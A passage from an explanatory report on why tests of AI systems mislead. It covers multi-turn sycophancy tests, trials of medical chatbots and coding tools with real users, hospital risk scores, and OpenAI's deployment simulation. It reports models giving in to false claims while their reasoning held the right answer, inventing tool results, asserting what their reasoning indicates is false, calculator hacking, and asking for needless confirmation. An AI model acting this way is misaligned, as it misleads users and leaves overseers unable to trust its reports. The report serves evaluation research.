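| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own score.

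These results show that a five-turn test misses many failures. They don't show that a model becomes more likely to give in as a conversation continues, because the total share of failed conversations can only rise with more turns. Of the 75 false facts GPT-5.6 Terra was still resisting after five turns, it gave in on 20 (27%) within the next five. In each later set of five turns, it gave in on between 11% and 17% of those that remained. The lower rates don't mean it became firmer, because it had already given in on the questions where it was weakest.

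The results also depend on how the simulated user argues. Fixed scripts from the 2025 test got DeepSeek V4 Pro to give in on 20% of the false facts within five turns, while the simulated user that adapted its arguments got it to give in on 50%. When DeepSeek gave in, its written reasoning still contained the correct answer 83% of the time, so a test of factual knowledge would miss most of these failures.

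*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in simulated conversations with more ordinary pressure than a 25-turn argument, such as a worried employee who wants help to justify manipulating test data. Each conversation had five messages from the user and five replies. Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic, failing in 26.2% of 390 scenarios. GPT-6-Astra failed in 27.4%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the most, at 64.4%. The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower.

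In this test, 94% of the failures that the automated judge cited came after the first reply. If failures were equally common in all five replies, the share would be 80%. The simulated users had only begun to press their case by the first reply, which probably explains some of the difference.

Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy to 3.1% for GPT-6-Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but made them worse at responding to people's feelings. In a separate set of 110 scenarios, GPT-6-Astra ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared, or overrode their choices, 15.5% of the time, up from 0.9%. Gemini's rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. When the instructions asked for both accuracy and warmth, GPT-6-Astra was sycophantic in 8.2% of scenarios and Gemini in 24.9%, and neither was colder than without special instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted these instructions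 to do well under their own scoring rules, so they may work less well in real conversations.

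## Language models tested alone and tested with people

Many tests of language models leave out the user. The model answers a complete, clearly written question, and a person or program marks the answer. In use, someone has to decide what to tell the model and what to do with its reply. Two randomised trials, one of medical advice and one of programming, measured what happens when people make these decisions.

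### Medical advice for the public

Researchers at the University of Oxford asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to imagine they were ill and work out what was wrong. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trial, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

Doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right answers. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a crippling headache on a night out. It hurts him to look down, which is an important clue. He also drinks regularly and has just finished stressful exams, which are false leads. He has bleeding around the brain and should go to hospital immediately.

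Each participant had to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports each model's scores alone, and VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reports the scores of the people using the models.

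| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |

The control group, which did not use a language model, named a relevant condition 47.0% of the time. People who used one did so less often, and they were no better at choosing what to do.

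Testing the models without users would have shown a developer that they were weak at choosing the right action, which they did only 56% of the time on average. But it would not have shown how rarely users would name a relevant condition. The models named one 95% of the time when tested alone, while their users did so about a third of the time.

### Where the right diagnosis got lost

The researchers read the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. Some users left out important details. One who was supposed to have gallstones told Command R+ about severe stomach pains and vomiting that seemed to follow takeaway meals, but didn't mention where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the user accepted this.

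The models' answers also changed greatly with small differences in wording. GPT-4o treated nearly identical symptoms as an emergency in one conversation and as a minor headache in another.

Even when a model mentioned the right condition, users often didn't choose it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. Users kept an average of 1.33, and about a third of those were correct. Bean and colleagues write that replies often mixed good and bad information, and that users struggled to tell them apart.

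GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in 65.7% of its conversations with people. At most 34.5% of those people gave a relevant condition as their final answer. This suggests a loss of about 29 percentage points before the model named a relevant condition, and of at least 31 between then and the person's final answer. Teaching people to describe their symptoms better would address only the first loss. The paper concludes that a medical chatbot for the public would have to ask for the information it needs, because users can't be expected to know what matters.

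The participants were not ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. A person with gallstones knows where it hurts without finding it in a written description. But the user experience specialist Nathalie Volkheimer told VentureBeat that someone in severe pain may write worse messages than a healthy volunteer. The participants also used the models without the extra instructions that products such as ChatGPT add, and the trial included no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

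### Exam questions and simulated patients

The three models did well on MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, but their scores poorly predicted how well their users would do. An exam question states the relevant facts and lists the possible answers, so it doesn't test either of the stages at which the Oxford participants lost information.

The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model. They gave it each scenario and told it to act as the patient, use everyday language, keep its messages short, and avoid using medical knowledge or inventing symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

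This test would have revealed a little over half of the drop from 94.9% to 34.5%. But because its result of 60.7% is well above the control group's 47.0%, a developer would still have wrongly concluded that the chatbot helped people identify their condition. People did better without it.

Simulated users can also make a system look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer service tasks for an online shop. Tests with simulated users underestimated AI agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a developer who relied on simulations would know least about how the system served those customers.

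Simulated users may still be good enough for choosing between systems. *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark of how closely simulated users resemble people, cites an earlier project, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did. That project covered only mathematics tutoring and document writing. A simulation can rank systems correctly even when it gets their scores wrong. For example, if three chatbots succeed with 45%, 35% and 25% of people but with 70%, 60% and 50% of simulated users, the simulation puts them in the right order but overstates each success rate by 25 percentage points.

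A developer could have run most of the Oxford trial before release, since acting out a written scenario puts no patient at risk. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes a shared service that would run such tests with large panels of people. It uses the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase questions and use the answers, and argues that most benchmarks treat this variety as noise to remove. Panel results would go out of date, though. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google staff, points out that people keep changing their prompts as they get used to a model. It recommends pilots and usability tests before release and continued monitoring afterwards.

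### Experienced programmers with and without AI

In programming, the user is often an expert who can check the model's work. Early experiments suggested that AI made programmers much faster. In one, people with an AI assistant finished a basic web server 56% faster. But that was a small, self-contained task, and the model's training data probably included many similar examples.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, averaged more than a million lines. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and METR paid them $150 an hour. For each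 task, the researchers decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

S was 0.19, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. The developers predicted beforehand that it would take 76 minutes, and afterwards they believed it had taken 80. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted about 61 or 62. The tool could easily have looked successful in a product survey or in an A/B test based on approval, like the one that favoured the flattering GPT-4o update.

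The estimated slowdown of 19% is uncertain, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. It includes a correction for difficulty, because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. Without this correction, the difference is 34%.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the developers' expertise was part of the reason for the slowdown, since they knew things about their projects that were not written down anywhere the model could read. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better. The researchers warn that comparisons between such small groups of tasks are only suggestive, and that AI could well speed people up on new projects or unfamiliar code.

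### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that can complete a whole task on their own. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Time per task with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
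| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR believes the true saving was probably larger, and calls these results very weak evidence of its size. Many developers had become so used to AI that they no longer wanted to do half their work without it, and some refused to join the study. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

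Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four, for an overall saving of 23%. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. The coin toss makes the comparison fair for the six submitted tasks, but the trial has no data on the other four, which is another case of the selective labels problem.

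Other developers dropped tasks after the coin toss, which makes even that comparison unfair. If three tasks would take one, two and nine hours without AI, the average is four hours. If the developer drops the longest, the average falls to one and a half, and AI looks less useful than it is. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

Recording the time spent on each task had also become harder, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting has no obvious way to divide the hour between the two.

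People stayed away partly because they were enthusiastic about AI and partly because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Some of the bias was probably also present in the first trial. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. AI may therefore have slowed the developers' work as a whole by somewhat less than the 19% measured in that trial.

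A reanalysis partly supports METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those where developers had expected AI to help a lot. If the withheld tasks were more extreme versions of these, leaving them out lowered the estimate. But 12% is modest for tasks on which developers expected substantial savings, so their reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that the savings on the withheld tasks were huge.

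METR is considering other designs, but each has a drawback. Assigning whole developers to work with or without AI would stop them from choosing task by task, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also remove the choice, but it would mean returning to less realistic work.

Records of ordinary work avoid the problem, because nobody has to give up AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so it's hard to know how much of this AI caused. But AI may have added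 review work that METR's trials could have missed, since METR timed the person who wrote the code and not the colleagues who reviewed it.

### Doctors and newer models

Developers have released much better models since both original trials, and some later results are more encouraging. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions about medical cases correctly by themselves and 82.6% with a language model. They changed wrong answers to right ones nearly five times as often as the reverse. Some of the gain may come from thinking about the same question twice.

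The doctors still often rejected the model's good advice and followed its bad advice. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. A test of the model alone would measure how often its advice was right, but not how well doctors could tell good advice from bad.

A chatbot can also take over deciding which information matters. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital where doctors watched every conversation. The doctors never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of stops could be about 3%. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company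 paid for it.

Neither result replaces a repeat of the Oxford trial with current models, because the doctors had the training to judge an answer and the patients had a doctor watching. Both studies suggest that the gap can be much smaller when spotting errors is not left to an untrained user.

### An AI check on clinicians' notes in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, narrowed the gap using GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship, treat most of its patients. A tool called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, checks the officers' notes for mistakes.

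*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of an AI tool for clinicians. In the first, from February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to ask for feedback. Penda's staff reviewed 100 cases, gave 85 of the replies one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale, and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

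The second version reads the notes whenever a clinician finishes a section, so nobody has to decide what to ask. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem and a yellow one for a moderate concern, which the clinician can ignore. A red warning, for a serious risk, stays on screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

Penda had to work out many of the details by trying the tool with clinicians. At first it planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also gave too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold so that clinicians wouldn't ignore the warnings. The tool had a larger effect after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it.

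Korom and colleagues compared visits to clinicians who had the second version with visits to clinicians who did not, 39,849 visits in total. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. When GPT-4.1 graded the visits, the reductions were 19% and 22%, so a developer who relied on an AI grader would have reported a larger benefit. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the warnings. The share of visits that got a red warning on the first check fell from 45% to 35%.

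Penda and OpenAI employees carried out this study. The doctors judged care from written notes, and a warning about a missing detail can lead a clinician to write more without treating the patient any differently. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also didn't test the design features separately, so the evidence for each one comes mainly from Penda's experience during development.

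A later trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 of their patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that the odds of the notes containing an appropriate diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high in the group with the tool, as were the odds of an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the group without it.

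After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reverses the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another supplied 90 and 585. The adjusted estimate amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, a difference that a trial of this size can't reliably detect when 98% of patients have no treatment failure.

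Individual patients may still have benefited. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a baby who turned out to have a heart defect. But much of the tool's good advice had no effect. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel judged their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified 72% of the time.

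## Hospital risk scores whose results in use can mislead

Hospitals use scores that predict which patients are about to get worse, so that staff can act early. If staff respond to a warning and the patient recovers, the records show a warning with no emergency after it, which looks the same as a false alarm. A score that works can therefore seem inaccurate when it is judged by patient outcomes.

### A useful score that looks wrong

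Suppose a score flags 100 patients, and 50 of them would deteriorate with ordinary care. In a test on old records, its precision is 50%. After release, staff treat everyone it flags, and treatment prevents 40 of the 50 cases. Only 10 flagged patients deteriorate, so precision falls to 10%. A hospital that looked only at precision might switch the score off, and 40 more of every 100 such patients would then deteriorate.

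Hospital risk scores can be self-defeating predictions, a kind of performative prediction in which acting on a forecast makes it less accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. More effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same can happen at job centres when people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment get training and then find work.

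### An accurate score that does harm

The reverse can happen when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as the model predicted. After retraining on such deaths, the model puts the chance at 0%. If ECMO improves, the hospital won't find out whether it now helps these patients, because none of them receive it.

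van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a model can keep its accuracy while decisions based on it harm patients. In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with late-stage cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest, which means patients with slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating the people it helps.

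Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Sixty of the slow-growing group survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Before the change, the fast-growing group gets radiotherapy and the model's AUC is 0.60. Afterwards, that group doesn't get it and 20 more people die within six months, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are further apart.

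The proof covers a simple setting in which the model divides patients into two groups and the mix of patients stays the same after release. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now treats only one of the groups. If it treats the group with the better forecast, and treatment doesn't reduce either group's chance of a good outcome, the AUC will stay the same or rise. The new policy does harm if it takes away a treatment that was helping or introduces one that hurts. These results don't depend on how accurate the model was on old records, so a good test result before release doesn't guarantee benefit.

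Under these conditions, the same change in AUC can mean opposite things.

| Patients the hospital now treats | Patients it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |

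The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the 100 flagged patients in the last. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer these rules for judging models that hospitals have already used without a proper trial, and don't recommend them for approving new models. The proof doesn't cover hospitals that treated some patients and not others before they had a model, as most hospitals did.

The paper also doesn't show how often such harm occurs, because it uses no patient data. But its simulations suggest that the harm doesn't depend on extreme assumptions, since a harmful model's AUC could rise by more than 0.1 with ordinary treatment effects. Some real scores are also meant for the kind of use that creates this risk. For example, doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

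In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration (whether predicted risks match actual rates) would reveal a change, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after release, the hospital has either kept its treatment decisions the same or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. But a helpful model also loses its calibration, for example when it predicts that 50% of patients will deteriorate and its use reduces the rate to 10%. A hospital that monitors accuracy alone could therefore keep a harmful model or withdraw a useful one. The researchers criticise US and European regulators for concentrating on predictive performance in their guidance on monitoring medical AI.

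One remedy is to predict each patient's outcome separately for each treatment. Such a model would predict a 60% chance for patients with slow-growing tumours, with or without radiotherapy, and for those with fast-growing tumours, 40% with it and 20% without. Doctors could then see that only the second group benefits from radiotherapy. However, the hospital couldn't have learned the 20% from its own records, because it had always treated everyone.

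### Retraining on outcomes that a model has changed

Developers often retrain a model when its accuracy drops. In the first example, the retrained score would put the risk for patients like the 100 it had flagged at only 10%. If it then stopped flagging them, staff would stop treating them early, and the number who deteriorate would return to 50 in every 100.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated such retraining with the records of 130,000 patients from two US hospital systems. One model predicted death after admission to intensive care. The researchers split the records into ten periods and assumed that in each period, staff acted on some of the model's correct warnings and saved the patients concerned. They changed these patients' recorded outcomes from death to survival, then retrained the model on the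 altered data.

Accuracy fell quickly even when staff saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted. After one round of retraining, the AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model whose warnings had no effect. With every version set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors the model wrongly flagged rose from 56% to 73%.

Part of this drop probably comes from the simulation's assumption that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe would die because staff paid them less attention. Such deaths are hard to predict, so a model that has to catch 90% of all deaths must flag many more people to include them. Averaged over all rounds, the model correctly left 60% of survivors unflagged when its warnings had no effect, 48% when staff saved 5% of correctly flagged patients, and 41% when they saved half. The deaths from neglect would help explain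 why saving ten times as many patients lowered the figure by only seven more percentage points. Vaid and colleagues maintain, however, that retraining harms a model even with little or no neglect.

One model can also distort the data used to train another. In a second simulation, the hospital first used a model that predicted kidney injury, then trained a new one to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When the first model's warnings prevented half of the outcomes it correctly predicted, 185 of those 404 patients survived instead. The new model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but it wrongly flagged 46% of survivors instead of 37%.

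The researchers tried removing patients whose care a prediction had changed, and telling the model which patients they were. Neither fully restored accuracy, and both require a record of when staff act on a prediction, which hospitals often don't keep. In Mount Sinai's announcement of the published study, Vaid recommends that hospitals start keeping one. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, instead use causal inference, a set of methods for estimating the effect of an action, to monitor models whose warnings change patients' outcomes.

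### The Epic sepsis model

A score can also get poor results in use because it predicts poorly. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a sepsis score in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis risk score on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the score missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), and about 12% of those alerts were correct. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not already received timely antibiotics.

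Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how each was measured. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A score could therefore count as a correct prediction even if doctors already suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A later study, which the University of Michigan describes in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the score could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

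van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a low AUC like the one from 2021 could in principle mean that a score was preventing the cases it predicted. The numbers make this unlikely. Alerts can prevent cases that the score catches, but they can't explain 1,709 cases that it didn't. For the score to have caught even two thirds of all cases, including any that its alerts prevented, the alerts would have had to prevent about 2,575 cases, more than the number that occurred.

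In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
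| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision when set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This comparison is further evidence that the original was a weak model. During the study, the software still calculated the original score, but only the second version sent alerts. If prevented cases had been lowering the original's AUC, they should have lowered the second version's more, because staff were acting on its warnings. But the second version did better at every site. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* also combined outside studies covering 922,754 patients and found that the original had an AUC of only 0.65.

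The second version's accuracy may be somewhat inflated. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert that prompts a doctor to order them can therefore help the patient meet the definition, and the alert then counts as correct. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small, but all four health systems had already been using alerts from the original version, so the earlier rates may have been inflated too. The second version still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

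The researchers did not study whether the alerts improved patients' health. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### What a comparison group shows

To tell a useful score from a failed or harmful one, a hospital needs to know what would have happened to the flagged patients without the score. It could calculate the score on every ward but show it to staff on only some, chosen at random. The table gives made-up results per 100 flagged patients.

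| Type of score | Bad outcomes where staff see the score | Bad outcomes where the score is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 10 | 50 |
| Failed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful | 70 | 50 |

The useful score and the failed one both have 10% precision in use, so the hospital can tell them apart only by checking the wards where the score was hidden. The harmful score looks the most accurate. If both columns showed 50, the score would be accurate but staff would be gaining nothing from it. The hospital should also compare outcomes for all patients, flagged or not, because staff who are busy with alerts may neglect unflagged patients.

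The Kenyan trial of AI Consult made this kind of comparison by giving the tool to some clinical officers and not others. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. It can also be hard to hide a score that staff already rely on. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both sepsis scores with the alerts hidden from staff, but the hospitals needed the alerts to care for patients.

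### Different outcomes under the same cut-off

Outcome statistics can also mislead when someone uses them to check whether a decision-maker treats two groups equally. The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test, which compares how well decisions turn out for the people selected from each group. If approved borrowers from one group repay more often, the lender may have held that group to a higher standard.

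The outcome test can indicate discrimination where there is none. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of a group in which some applicants have a 95% chance of repaying a loan and the rest have a 50% chance. If the chances in a second group are 85% and 50%, a lender that approves everyone with at least an 80% chance will see 5% of its borrowers from the first group default and 15% from the second. The test would suggest that the lender had held the first group to a higher standard, although the lender used the same cut-off for both.

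The test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose the lender requires an 80% chance of repaying from group A and a 90% chance from group B. In group A, half the applicants have a 98% chance and half have an 84% chance, so the lender approves them all and 91% repay. In group B, half have a 91% chance and half have an 85% chance, so the lender approves only the first half, and 91% of them repay. The repayment rates are equal, even though the lender rejected applicants from group B who were more likely to repay than half of those it approved from group A.

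Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. The lender's standard determines who is just good enough to be approved, but the average also includes people far above the cut-off, and their number depends on how risk is spread within each group. The same problem arises in hiring, and *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) notes that an auditor usually can't observe how true qualifications are distributed. In a hospital, a sepsis score with one alert threshold can have different precision for older and younger patients simply because more of the older patients are far above it.

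Comparing only people close to the cut-off would avoid the problem, but there may be too few of them. In the first lending example, nobody in either group has a chance of exactly 80%. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) introduces a threshold test, which jointly estimates the cut-off and the spread of risk for each group. Its results on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina indicate that the ordinary outcome test can mislead on real data too.

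## Forecasting a chatbot's behaviour from past conversations

By the time a company finishes a new chatbot model, it usually has millions of users' conversations with the previous one. OpenAI replays a sample of them with the new model to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation, and compares its forecasts with what happened. The paper measures outcomes by the rate of faulty replies, so it doesn't cover how those replies affected users.

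### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has six steps.

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of fault that nobody was tracking, and add any important ones to the list.
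5. Have a language model grade every reply for each fault on the list. The share of replies with a fault is the forecast for that fault.
6. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for books on a subject, got a list, and then asked whether the third book exists. The simulation keeps those three messages, deletes GPT-5.2's answer to the last one, and has GPT-5.4 write a new answer. If 30 out of 100,000 replies generated this way contain invented facts, the forecast is 30 per 100,000.

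The simulation estimates the new model's fault rate on conversations that people had with the old model. In the notation of performative prediction, this is Risk(θ, D(φ)), where θ is the new model, φ is the old model, and the loss is 1 for a faulty reply and 0 for any other. The fault rate after release is Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is measured on conversations that people have with the new model.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

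The researchers tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate speech or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing the result of a search. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies, so a grading mistake it made equally often in both would not show up as a forecasting error.

### What OpenAI predicted in advance

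The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team filed its forecasts and planned statistical tests in a public registry on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until April 21.

The team therefore made the forecasts in the main analysis without knowing the outcome, but did not finish them before release. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls them "pre-registered" without mentioning the revision.

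The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's existing safety tests, which use real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. These tests cover only nine of the 20 faults. The other forecast was that each fault would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

### Forecasts that were right and wrong

The simulation was good at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which one of the nine comparable faults changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

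The gap between the simulation and the difficult prompts is based on few cases. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model gave unsafe replies in the test, so it predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. It still seems fair to count them, because a test that can't detect a change is a poor warning system. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

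The median error in the forecast rates was a factor of 1.5, such as a forecast of 10 per 100,000 when the real rate was 15. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some faults are always far more common than others, so a forecast that copied the old rates would also correlate well with the new ones.

Results for individual faults in GPT-5.4 varied a lot. The figures are per 100,000 replies.

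| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

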